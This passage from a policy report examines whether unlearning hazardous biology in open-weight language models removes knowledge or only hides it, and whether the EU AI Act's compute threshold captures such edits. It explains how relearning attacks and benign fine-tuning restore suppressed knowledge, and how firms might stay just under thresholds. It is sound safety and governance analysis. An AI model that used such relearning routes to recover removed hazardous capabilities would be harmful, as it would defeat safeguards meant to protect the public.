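The AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if a notified body has to assess the device. Under the July 2026 amendment, the X-ray software will have to meet the AI Act as well as medical device law from 2 August 2028, unless it is already on the market by then and its design does not change significantly.

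This exemption uses nearly the same words as the transitional rule for older devices, so the Medical Device Coordination Group guidance may be the best indication of how authorities will read it. If they follow the guidance, the maker could hide the tuberculosis result in 2029 and stay exempt, but retraining the network would probably bring the whole product under the Act's high-risk requirements. They don't have to follow it, because it concerns a different law and isn't binding even under that law.

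Once the AI Act's requirements apply, planning changes in advance also helps providers under the Act. In CERRE's hospital example, the provider had declared its update in a change control plan, so the update is probably not a substantial modification under Article 43(4).

In December 2025, the Commission proposed revising the EU's device regulations to introduce predetermined change control plans, which a manufacturer would agree on with its notified body. The proposal would also take medical devices off the list of products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, leaving AI in devices mainly to device law. It would take effect only if Parliament and the Council adopt it.

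### How far the analogy holds

Device regulators judge a change by its effects. In one FDA example, a maker changes the company logo in the background of every screen. This may require changes to many parts of the program, but it probably doesn't require a new 510(k), because the logo has no effect on patients. A small adjustment to an alarm threshold can require one. The Commission's one-third test instead measures compute, so the firm in case A could delete nearly everything its model knows about viruses while using only a tiny fraction of the test's compute threshold.

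The size of a change plays a small part in device law, as a warning sign. The FDA thinks that a complete rewrite of a device's core algorithm may need a new 510(k) even if the maker claims the same performance, because such a large change may affect performance indirectly. A compute threshold could work the same way for general-purpose models, by identifying changes so large that a regulator should assume they have an effect. This is close to the Commission's reasoning. But the FDA never assumes that a change has little effect just because the change is small.

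The FDA also notes that unintended effects are less likely when programmers have divided software into separate modules. Neural networks have few clear boundaries between their parts. When the company retrained its network to forget tuberculosis, the network got worse at detecting pneumonia, and fine-tuning a language model on one subject can change its answers on others. This is a reason to test an edited model on more than the subject of the edit.

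The analogy is weakest on the baseline. The FDA cleared the X-ray software for five conditions, and the file records how well it found each of them, so anyone can check the changed product against that record to see whether it still does what doctors were promised. The original developer of case A's model promised nothing about virology. A regulator could measure how well the original model answers questions about viruses, but the score would not show how much of that ability anyone needs, so nobody could say whether losing it is a failure, an improvement or neither.

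The lack of an intended use causes a similar problem. Device regulators weigh benefit against risk for a known group of patients, as with the 400 false alarms and the 18 lost warnings. In case A, the removal benefits possible victims of an engineered virus but harms unknown users with legitimate questions. It is hard to see how a firm could weigh one against the other, and the result would change with every product built on the model.

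In one respect, a general-purpose model is more like a component than a finished device. Under the US quality rules in the eCFR, a component can be software, and companies that make only components are exempt. The maker of the finished device is responsible for the whole device. If EU law followed this approach, a company that built a medical assistant on case A's model would have to discover that the model no longer recognises botulism, and the firm that edited the model would have no duties. This approach makes sense for harms that depend on the final product, but it works badly for dangers from the model itself, because someone who downloads the weights to misuse them will never build a finished product for a regulator to inspect.

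Small companies can evidently cope with rules based on a change's effects. According to European Union figures, Europe has more than 38,000 medical technology companies, and small and medium-sized firms make up about 90% of the industry. But each company tests a product with a defined use, and many changes require only a note in a file. A firm would have far more to do if it had to examine every possible effect of an edit to a general-purpose model.

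The duty to write that note would be easier to copy, like the similar duty under the Cyber Resilience Act.

The FDA's suspicion of safety improvements also makes sense for AI models, at least in part. Its rule on intent would require a review in case A because the firm wants to reduce a serious risk. A full review of every safety edit would be excessive when the original model is already public. But a firm that advertises the removal should have to show that it works, because the advertising encourages customers to drop their own filters, just as a hospital may stop double-checking a device whose maker says the fault is fixed.

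## Does unlearning remove knowledge or hide it?

A model that stops answering questions about viruses may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have the knowledge in its weights but fail to use it. The one-third test gives the same result either way because it only measures compute, but the result of a behavioural test may depend on when a regulator compares the original and edited models. On the day of release, hidden knowledge looks the same as lost knowledge. After some further training, a model with hidden knowledge may score almost as well as it did before the edit, which suggests that its capabilities hardly changed.

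The added-risk test depends less on whether the knowledge is removed or hidden, but any claim that the edited model is safer than the original fails if people can easily restore the knowledge. A firm whose edit weakened refusals might need to make that claim to qualify for Hacker and Holweg's exception for changes that mostly improve a model. Under the foreseen-change test, an original developer that approves removals in advance has to decide how durable they must be.

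The Commission's general standard gives firms an incentive to remove knowledge less thoroughly. Thorough removal changes the model's capabilities, which is a reason to treat the firm as a provider, whereas a firm that does the job badly can say that the capabilities are still there.

### What removal would mean

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine that it dated from 1949 and that the training texts gave that year instead. If unlearning fully removes the fact, the edited weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two situations. In symbols:

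I(U(θ), Y) = 0

The mutual information I(Y; U(θ)) measures how much the edited weights reveal about the answer to the question. Y is the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure. If the mutual information is zero, nobody can work out the answer from the edited weights, whatever method they use. This definition of removal only suits facts that people can't guess from general knowledge.

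Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so researchers try to recover the knowledge instead. If they can do so without teaching it to the model again, it was still there. A failed attempt doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because somebody else might still recover it.

A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), distinguishes degrees of forgetting. At the lowest level, the model no longer gives the unwanted answers to ordinary questions, but its weights may still contain the knowledge. At the next level, the edit weakens the knowledge without eliminating it. At the highest level, even someone with full access to the weights can't recover it. The survey calls this last level an open challenge. It is the level that matters in cases A and B, because anyone who downloads the edited model has full access to its weights.

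### Raising the error on unwanted text

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Its error on each token, called the loss, is:

loss = −log(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.7, and a probability of 1% gives 4.6. Ordinary training adjusts the weights in many small steps to lower the average loss. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, reverses the direction of these steps on the unwanted texts, so the model gets worse at predicting them.

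The loss can rise without limit, and *K-Bench* (2026), a test of unlearning methods, warns that such methods can badly damage a model's general ability. Researchers therefore often train on ordinary texts at the same time and minimise a combined loss:

L = −L(forget) + α × L(retain)

L(forget) is the average loss on the unwanted texts, and L(retain) is the average loss on texts whose content the model should keep. The number α sets the balance between the two. A high α protects general ability but leaves more of the unwanted knowledge usable.

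Gradient ascent trains a model only to make worse predictions on the texts it is meant to unlearn. The model can do this by losing the facts or by keeping them but no longer using them on such texts, and the loss doesn't show which has happened.

### Disrupting the model's internal signals

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). A language model processes text in layers. For every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. RMU changes the weights so that these signals become useless on hazardous text but stay the same on ordinary text. Its loss also has two parts:

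L = L(forget) + α × L(retain)

L(forget) = average of ‖h_new(t) − c × u‖² over the tokens t of hazardous texts

L(retain) = average of ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖² over the tokens t of ordinary texts

- h_old(t) and h_new(t) are the activations for token t at one chosen layer, in the original and the edited model.
- u is a random direction, which stays fixed throughout the training.
- c is a number that sets how far to push the activations in that direction.
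- ‖…‖² is the squared distance between two lists of numbers.

The first part pulls the activations for every hazardous token towards the same meaningless point, and later layers have difficulty processing them. The second part penalises any change to the activations on ordinary text. Li and colleagues found that adjusting the weights of three layers was enough. Facts stored in the other layers may well survive, and Li and colleagues themselves write that RMU perhaps obscures knowledge more than it unlearns it.

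### The first results

To measure the effect, Li and colleagues wrote the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) test, which consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The preprint describes 4,157 questions, and the conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* describes 3,668. The questions cover knowledge close to hazardous knowledge, such as its precursors, and experts removed anything sensitive before publication. A model with a low score probably lacks knowledge needed for misuse, but a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a plan.

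Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open-weight models. The table shows each model's percentage of correct answers before and after. The general test is MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects. Guessing gives 25% on all three tests.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | General test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
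| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

These numbers were impressive in 2024. On Zephyr-7B, three earlier methods left the biology score between 43.8% and 59.5%, yet lowered the general score far more, to between 40.7% and 51.2%.

Li and colleagues also looked for hidden knowledge by training simple classifiers to read the right answers from the edited models' activations. The classifiers did only slightly better than guessing. An automated search for a prompt that would make the edited Yi-34B answer also failed, though it covered just one question from each subject. Li and colleagues concluded that RMU does more than superficially mask the knowledge.

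That conclusion did not extend to further training. Li and colleagues had in mind companies that keep their weights private and can apply unlearning just before offering a model to customers. They left relearning in open models to future work, so RMU's good scores provide little evidence about cases A and B.

### Whether the knowledge comes back

Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearning removes knowledge or hides it. They took sets of facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and divided each set into five groups of 157. They made a model unlearn all five groups, trained it again on four of them, and tested it on the fifth. Because the facts are independent, training on four groups could not teach the model the fifth, so if it answers those questions correctly, the knowledge was still in its weights after unlearning.

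They measured the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the edited model after the further training / accuracy of the original model after the same training

Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B, a model the size of case A's, and tried RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training, and training on wrong answers. For knowledge from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method when the edit reduced accuracy on the knowledge to be kept by no more than 5%. Even when they applied RMU so forcefully that this accuracy fell to 25%, the model could still recover most of the facts about years.

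The recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original model scores 60%, a recovery rate of 88% means the edited model scores about 53%. It has then regained 28 of the 35 points above chance, or 80%. The groups were also small, so each score is uncertain by up to 5.5 percentage points. Neither limitation changes the conclusion that most of the knowledge had only been hidden.

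Deeb and Roger got a different result when they invented people with random birthdays, taught the model those birthdays by fine-tuning, and then made it unlearn them. The recovery rate was below 35% after unlearning by gradient ascent or by training on wrong answers, though it was still high after RMU. They suspect that facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning are easier to unlearn. If so, experiments with invented facts make unlearning look more effective than it would be in case A, where the model learned its biology from 15 trillion tokens of ordinary training.

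More recent methods are still vulnerable to relearning. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested a new method, RMU and a third method on Zephyr-7B. None withstood further training, and nearly all of the WMDP biology score returned after 200 steps. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) presents a method that slows relearning more than gradient ascent does, but a model retrained without the unwanted data relearns even more slowly. That experiment also used invented facts, so it may overstate how well the method works.

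The Gauss-Newton study offers a remedy for companies that keep control of their weights. If a customer fine-tunes the model through an online service, the company can apply the unlearning again, with little computation, before it returns the model. The firms in cases A and B can't do this because customers fine-tune the models on their own machines.

The customers can also restore the knowledge unintentionally. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless and unrelated tasks can undo unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also found that forgotten content returned after training on harmless data that did not include it. A company that fine-tunes case A's edited model on its own customer letters, just to write better ones, might therefore restore some of the virology without noticing. Under an added-risk test that took the edited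 model as the baseline, this company would have increased a risk and could become a provider.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures that existing unlearning methods suppress sensitive answers at the output stage while the knowledge remains in the model's internal signals. The relearning experiments fit this conjecture well, but they don't show where in the model the knowledge is stored.

A model can also work out a fact that it has really lost. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) finds that models can often infer removed facts from related facts that the edit left in place. If a firm removes the fact that Anna and Ben are siblings but leaves the names of their parents, the model can still infer that they are siblings. Similarly, even after a firm perfectly removes chosen texts on dangerous biology, a capable model may still reconstruct part of what they contained.

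### Leaving the texts out of the original training

A developer can avoid the problem by never teaching the model the unwanted material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One model was trained on all the texts. For the others, a program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The strictest version removed all flagged documents, about 8% to 9% of the total. In a milder version, a small AI model reviewed the flagged documents intended for the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones.

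The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests and much worse on dangerous biology. When O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on up to 300 million tokens of text on the filtered subject, in up to 10,000 steps, the models still showed substantial resistance to relearning it. The researchers estimate that filtering is more than ten times as durable as the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not change the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles a model's activations on harmful text.

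Filtering has limits too. If a user supplies a document containing the dangerous information, a filtered model can read it and use it. Adding circuit breaking helped against this, but no model withstood a combination of attacks. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 300 million tokens is not very much. Anyone who can run 100 training steps can probably run several thousand, and the researchers expect good training data to be harder for attackers to get than computing power. Their models were small and knew little, with even the unfiltered one getting only about half of the WMDP biology questions right. It is therefore uncertain how well the results carry over to a model like case B's, which can infer much more from what remains.

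In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with gradient ascent during the original training. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that raised the model's error on some of the medical documents they had filtered out. They counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table gives the results for their largest models, which have about 1 billion parameters. The extra loss is relative to the unfiltered model, so a higher number means worse answers.

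| Method | Extra loss on medical questions | Extra loss on biology questions | Tokens needed to catch up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents, with gradient ascent during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

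RMU damaged the model's medical answers the most, but with further training the model caught up almost as quickly as one with filtering alone. The model with gradient ascent during training gave slightly better medical answers at first but needed about 14 times as much further training as the RMU model to catch up. A regulator that ranked the four models by their initial test scores would have wrongly concluded that RMU's removal was the most lasting.

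Two million tokens is still only about 2% of the 100 million tokens assumed for the edits in cases A and B. It also seems to conflict with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens a model needed to predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model did, which it can probably do partly by picking up their vocabulary and style. *Deep Ignorance* tested models with questions about facts.

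Only whoever trains a model can use these methods, because the documents must be filtered out before training begins. The firm in case A receives a model that is already trained. If it trained a new one from scratch, it would no longer be modifying anybody's model. It can, however, look for an original model whose developer has already filtered the training data.

### What else disappears

In 2024, Li and colleagues found that RMU barely changed the three models' general scores and preserved their knowledge of college biology. But it greatly reduced their scores on introductory virology and computer security, the harmless subjects closest to the knowledge RMU was meant to remove.

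Part of the reason is the choice of ordinary texts used to show the model what to keep. Li and colleagues had collected harmless texts on biology and cybersecurity for this purpose, but RMU worked better with Wikipedia articles on all sorts of subjects, because texts too similar to the hazardous ones taught the model some of the unwanted knowledge again. The firm in case A would face the same choice, since the texts that best protect harmless virology are also the most likely to interfere with the removal. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes the problem to the method itself, which disturbs activations indiscriminately even where harmful and harmless knowledge overlap.

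Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry at all. They were unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

The experiment on medicine shows how easily a general test can miss this kind of damage. In the largest model, filtering followed by RMU raised the loss by 0.16 on general questions and by 1.13 on biology questions, about seven times as much. Filtering alone also made the biology answers worse, but by less. O'Brien and colleagues saw no harm to unrelated abilities, but warn that removing so much text may affect a model in ways standard tests don't cover.

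The company that builds a medical assistant on case A's model needs to know most about how the model performs on neighbouring subjects. A general score and a WMDP score give it almost no information about whether the model can still recognise an infection.

### What the law wants from unlearning

Lawyers and engineers often mean different things by "unlearning". In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), Bogen, Cooper and colleagues distinguish between removing the influence of particular training data from a model and suppressing particular content in its outputs. Achieving one goal doesn't achieve the other, and laws differ in which they require.

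Privacy law can require a company to remove knowledge from a model or only to hide it. If a person objects to a company having used their data, suppressing the answers may not be enough, because the data still influence the weights. The reliable way to remove that influence is to retrain the model without the data. But a model retrained without someone's phone number could still produce the number, since it has learned what phone numbers look like, and it might infer the person's health from data about similar people. In other situations, suppression may be enough. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union required Google to keep certain personal information out of search results in the EU, without necessarily requiring it to delete the underlying data.

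When a copyrighted work is removed, its content tends to reappear through other works that include it. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because those pictures included people's own photographs of the character.

What to remove is least definite when the goal of unlearning is safety. A few documents are dangerous in themselves, but much dangerous knowledge comes from combining harmless facts. Bogen and colleagues note that high-school chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, and nobody wants a model without that chemistry. A user can also include the missing information in a prompt and ask the model to explain it. Whether an answer does harm depends partly on what the user already knows and does next, which editing the model can't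 control.

They therefore advise policymakers not to expect a model that can do "everything but X". Courts and regulators should decide what counts as a reasonable effort for each legal purpose, and whether a company made that effort. They also thought technical methods were unlikely to improve much soon, and results since then have mostly proved them right about edits to finished models. The clearest progress has come from changing the original training, which someone modifying a finished model can't do.

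"Reasonable effort" is a sensible standard for deciding whether to fine a company whose model repeats a deleted address, but it is less useful for deciding whether an edited model is a new one. Under the Commission's guidelines, that depends on whether the model's capabilities or systemic risk changed significantly, and a company can try hard to remove knowledge without changing either.

### What a regulator could infer from a low score

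In the invented example for case A, the model's accuracy on dangerous biology fell from 80% to 28%. If those were WMDP scores, a regulator could conclude that someone who asks the model such questions in the ordinary way will get little help. The regulator could probably conclude the same about more dangerous questions. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and Zephyr-7B scored about the same on them as on the public test, both before and after RMU.

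The regulator could not conclude that the model lacks the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so a model with no knowledge of dangerous biology but good exam technique could score well above 28%. A score near 25% may mean that the edit has stopped the model from processing such questions properly, which RMU is designed to do and further training tends to reverse. To reduce the influence of guessing, they used 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone, and a second set of 1,076 that never presents the options side by side.

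When someone edits an open-weight model after training to remove knowledge, the better assumption for now is that most of that knowledge remains. A firm that claims otherwise should have to show it, and a regulator could ask for the following evidence.

| Evidence | What it could reveal |
| --- | --- |
| Written answers, and questions without options | A score that depends on the test format |
| Scores after fine-tuning on typical customer data | Knowledge that returns by accident |
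| Scores on one group of facts after experts have retrained the model on others | Knowledge that the edit only hid |
| Scores when the user supplies relevant documents | An ability to use dangerous information that the model does not hold |
| Scores on introductory virology, medicine and laboratory safety | Damage to harmless knowledge |

The original model should go through the same tests. Good results on every test would only show that these testers, with this much effort, did not recover the knowledge. The regulator would have to decide how much effort is enough, and it could reasonably ask for more in case B, where the model can do more with any recovered knowledge.

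Relearning speed is more informative with a comparison. As Deeb and Roger point out, a model that regains its score after a certain amount of training may have had hidden knowledge, or it may just learn fast. The ideal comparison is an otherwise identical model that was never trained on the dangerous texts. No such model exists for case A, but O'Brien and colleagues have published both their filtered and unfiltered models. The firm could apply its removal method to the unfiltered model and test whether it then relearns dangerous biology faster than the filtered one. If it does, the method probably hides knowledge, and the firm should expect the same from its own model.

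## Does computing power track how much a model has changed?

The Commission's one-third test requires only a multiplication, which makes it much easier than finding out whether a removal has lasted, a job that takes experts, time and repeated tests on two models. But the one-third test measures change well only if large changes need a lot of compute and small changes need little, and removals often don't fit that pattern.

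### The case for compute

A firm chooses the model and the amount of data, so it can calculate before it starts how much compute an edit will use and whether that will make the firm a provider. It can then budget for the duties or shrink the edit. Under a behavioural test, it would find out only after making the edit. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, list this delay among the drawbacks of criteria based on what the modified model can do.

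The figure is also easy to estimate. Two laboratories should get nearly the same result from the same numbers of parameters and tokens, whereas they could disagree about which virology questions to use in a test and how to score a refusal. In practice, regulators rely on what developers report and have no independent technical means of checking it, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), although supporters of compute thresholds say that outsiders can verify the figure. This matters little in cases A and B, because a firm whose edit used tens of thousands of times less compute than the threshold has no reason to lie about it.

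Small firms benefit most from a threshold based on computing power. On the annex's assumptions for Nvidia's H100 chips, reaching the threshold in case A takes about 135,000 hours of chip time, or 15 years on a single chip, so no small firm will cross it by accident. Williams and colleagues report that the Hugging Face platform hosted over 900,000 models in early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of others. If every modifier had to run a behavioural test, the AI Office could check only a few of the results.

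When developers train models from scratch, performance tends to improve steadily as training compute grows, a pattern that researchers call scaling laws. But these laws don't cover how much an edit changes a finished model, and a firm that wants a model to get worse at something doesn't have to teach it anything.

### What a removal costs

In case A, unlearning on 10 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute used in the original training. One H100 could do it in about 16 minutes. Real unlearning runs can be this short. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used RMU to make a small language model unlearn Korean in 500 steps, on at most about 4 million tokens of Korean.

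Removals that use this little computing power tend to hide knowledge, and Lee and colleagues investigated why. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English only. The second model is the ideal outcome of unlearning because it never learned Korean. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs matched those of the English-only model almost perfectly. When they trained both models on Korean, the fine-tuned one learned it much faster.

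A third network started from random weights and learned to imitate the same English-only model. It learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. The difference therefore came from the fine-tuned model's weights, not its outputs. It still had most of its old weights, and they still contained the knowledge.

### Training a fresh copy

This result suggests a more durable method. A firm unlearns the knowledge in the ordinary way, then trains a randomly initialised network to imitate the unlearned model. For each token, the new network (the student) reduces its distance from the unlearned model (the teacher):

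D = Σᵥ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

Here v is a possible next token, p(v) is the probability the teacher assigns to it, and q(v) is the probability the student assigns to it. D is zero when the two distributions are identical. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, which no longer show the unwanted knowledge, so it has little opportunity to acquire that knowledge. The firm doesn't have to filter the training texts, because on unwanted texts the student just learns to copy the teacher's useless predictions.

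Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods on two tasks: forgetting Korean while keeping English, and forgetting multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. They then trained each model for 500 steps to try to restore what it had lost, at ten learning rates, and reported the most successful attempt. The students resisted this retraining much better than models that had only gone through unlearning, and some came close to models trained on filtered data. RMU did less well in arithmetic. Its teacher answered only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems correctly, compared with 80% for the best method, and a student can inherit such flaws.

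A full copy takes as many training steps as the original model did. To save compute, the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned weights without discarding them:

θ(damaged) = (1 − α) × θ(unlearned) + α × β × N

θ stands for the weights, N is random noise, β sets how strong the noise is, and α sets how much of the old weights it replaces. The damaged network then learns from the undamaged one until it recovers at least 95% of the performance worth keeping, or until it has gone through the training data once. A higher α makes the removal more durable but the recovery longer. At its strongest, the method was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60% to 80% of the compute.

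The table applies these results to case A. The "light" version uses the proportion of data from an experiment on Google's Gemma-2-2B, described below.

| What the firm does | Training tokens | FLOP | Hours on one H100 | Share of original training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short unlearning run | 10 million | 4.8 × 10^17 | 0.3 | 1 in 1.5 million |
| Longer unlearning run | 100 million | 4.8 × 10^18 | 2.7 | 1 in 150,000 |
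| Light damage and distillation | 2.25 billion | 1.1 × 10^20 | 61 | 0.015% |
| *One-third threshold* | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10^23 | 135,000 | 33% |
| Strongest damage and distillation | 9–12 trillion | 4.3–5.8 × 10^23 | 243,000–324,000 | 60–80% |
| Retraining from scratch | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 404,000 | 100% |

Lee and colleagues measured computing power relative to retraining on filtered data. In the Korean experiment, the filtered data was only half of the original. In case A the filter would remove far less, so the computing power used for the original training is a fair substitute for the retraining figure.

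The one-third test therefore awkwardly imposes provider duties on a firm that spends 30 years of chip time removing the knowledge properly, but not on one that hides it in an afternoon. This result has some justification. The firm that removes the knowledge has rebuilt the whole network, and nobody knows how the new one behaves until somebody tests it. It has also used trillions of tokens of text, so a copyright policy and a public summary make sense. In case A, the paperwork would cost little compared with the computing. In case B, the firm would also have to comply with Article 55, and it might well choose to hide the knowledge instead to avoid that.

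A firm could also stop just below the threshold. In the language experiments, durability rose roughly in proportion to compute, so using 30% of the original training compute would give the firm part of the benefit. In a lighter version, the researchers made Gemma-2-2B unlearn the WMDP subjects, shrank its weights by a quarter, and distilled on only 0.015% as much data as the original training used. The model resisted relearning better than it did with unlearning alone, but its general test score was 4.88% lower. They suspect they distilled too little.

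All of these results come from small models, and the models in the two tasks with the strongest results had 100 million and 300 million parameters. Korean is also much easier to separate from English than dangerous virology is from medicine. The attempts to restore Korean used about 8 million tokens, far fewer than the 300 million tokens used in *Deep Ignorance*, so a removal that withstood them might not withstand longer training.

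### Which operations would count

The European Commission defines training compute in paragraph 118, but the paragraph with the one-third test refers readers to paragraph 115, which is about enforcement dates.

The computing used to train the student clearly counts in both cases. It is less clear whether the teacher's computing counts. The teacher has to process every token to produce the probabilities that the student imitates, which adds about a third to the operations. Lee and colleagues counted training steps, which leaves out the teacher's computing. If that computing counts, the strongest version uses 80% to 107% as much computing as the original training, and the firm reaches the threshold after 3.75 trillion tokens instead of 5 trillion.

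The compute used to run the teacher probably counts. In case A, the definition covers compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, and every update uses the teacher's outputs as its target. In case B, the Commission also includes the compute used to generate synthetic data that the firm keeps private. For distillation, the Commission excludes the compute used to train the parent model, but not the compute used to run it.

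A student that starts from random weights contains none of the original model's weights, so the Commission could regard it either as a modification of that model or as a new model that the firm developed itself. If it is a new model, the one-third test doesn't apply. The firm in case A would become a provider once it passed the general threshold of 10^23 FLOP, after training on about 2.1 trillion tokens, and it would have to document the whole model.

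In case B, the second view could even help the firm. If it trained a fresh copy on 4 trillion tokens, the student's training would take 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the systemic-risk threshold, and the original training would not count. Adding the compute used to run the teacher would bring the total to 1.28 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold. Starting from a partly damaged copy would not help the firm in this way, because the Commission counts the compute used to produce any weights a developer starts from.

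### Large changes from little compute

Removing safeguards is also cheap, so the one-third test can miss changes that raise risk.

Improving a model can also take little compute. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues, which measured the benefit of various techniques by how much extra training compute would produce the same gain. Most techniques matched more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and many matched more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Some of the techniques, such as better prompts, don't change the weights, so their benefits don't show whether a model is new.

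*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent commercial example that is closer to the legal question. The information company Thomson Reuters retrained Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model, for legal, tax and journalistic work. The final run took three weeks on at most 368 Nvidia B200 chips and cost less than $450,000 in chip time. The annex's formula gives at most about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP for this run, using a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second for each chip and 50% utilisation.

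The model's average score across the company's tests rose from 73.0% to 78.5%. Its score rose from 70.6% to 85.7% on a test of legal work by AI agents, and from 51.5% to 97.3% on a test of political neutrality. Its coding score fell from 43.9% to 39.9%. The company chose the tests, but a business building on the original model would want to know about changes of this size.

A run of that size would exceed a third of the original compute only if the original training took less than about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The model uses about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, so it would have to have been trained on fewer than about 22 trillion tokens. Two much smaller models in the Commission's annex were trained on 36 trillion, so the retrained model is probably below the threshold.

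If nobody could estimate the original compute, a fallback threshold would apply, which depends on the original model's class. At 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, the run would use more than 20 times the threshold for ordinary general-purpose models but less than a quarter of the one for models with systemic risk. The company could therefore become a provider by retraining a less risky model but not by doing the same retraining on a riskier one, which is hard to defend.

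### What critics would use instead

Williams and colleagues want a criterion to be a good proxy for risk, easy to measure, hard to game and not too inclusive. They find compute easy to measure but weak on the other three. A firm can stop just below a threshold or organise its training to need less compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists further ways to build a highly capable model while staying under a training threshold, including reusing parts of existing models and giving a model more computing time when it answers. None of the regimes it surveys attaches duties to that computing time.

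Williams and colleagues would start with rules for original developers and voluntary guidance for everyone. If modifiers could still raise risk to an unacceptable level, they would add duties for some modifiers, using a compute threshold together with a general risk criterion. They suggest setting the threshold very high at first, for example at 10% of the one that brings original developers under regulation. If original developers were regulated from 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for modifiers would be 10^24 FLOP, which is 12 times lower than the Commission's threshold for case B.

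They also discuss a criterion based on the type of data, such as whether a modifier fine-tuned a model on texts about biological weapons. This would catch dangerous edits that use little compute, but it would also catch the firms in cases A and B, which train on such texts to remove what they contain. A regulator that used this criterion would have to check whether the training raised or lowered the model's error on those texts.

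Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) make a more general objection to compute thresholds in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a CERRE paper produced with support or input from members including Amazon and Microsoft. They argue that companies and authorities will focus on calculating compute and neglect the risk it is meant to indicate. They are particularly worried about distillation, because a small model can inherit the dangers of a large one and still fall below the threshold. They recommend that the AI Office reconsider the thresholds.

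They also mention the number of users as a simple measure, which is harder to game and reflects how many people a risk could reach. It would not help here because it doesn't measure how much an edit changed the model, nobody can count the users of a model that people download, and one user is enough to engineer a virus.

Meyers and colleagues also expect the thresholds to become less useful as the AI Office gains experience, because it will have few enough systemic-risk providers to assess each one individually. That is plausible for the companies that train the largest models, but not for modifiers, who are far more numerous and mostly unknown to the AI Office. Meyers and colleagues themselves want more predictability about when a modifier becomes a provider, which compute thresholds offer.

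### Testing the proxy

Whether compute predicts a change in behaviour is a question that experiments could answer. The European Commission cites none for its one-third figure. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a way to run them. For each method of changing a model, a regulator would:

1. choose measures that describe the change, such as its cost, its compute, the amount and variety of data, or its strength
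2. design experiments that vary these measures systematically
3. apply them to several models
4. compare the capability profiles of the original and changed models
5. set a threshold for a measure, or a combination of measures, if it predicts the difference well enough.

How compute relates to change in a model depends on the technique. Some kinds of fine-tuning update only a small set of added weights, which takes much less compute than updating all the model's weights. Quantisation, which stores each weight with less precision, can make a model worse without any training. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat compute, cost and data as inapplicable to quantisation, so the strength of the change is the only measure left. They suggest storing three older models at 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight and measuring what each loses.

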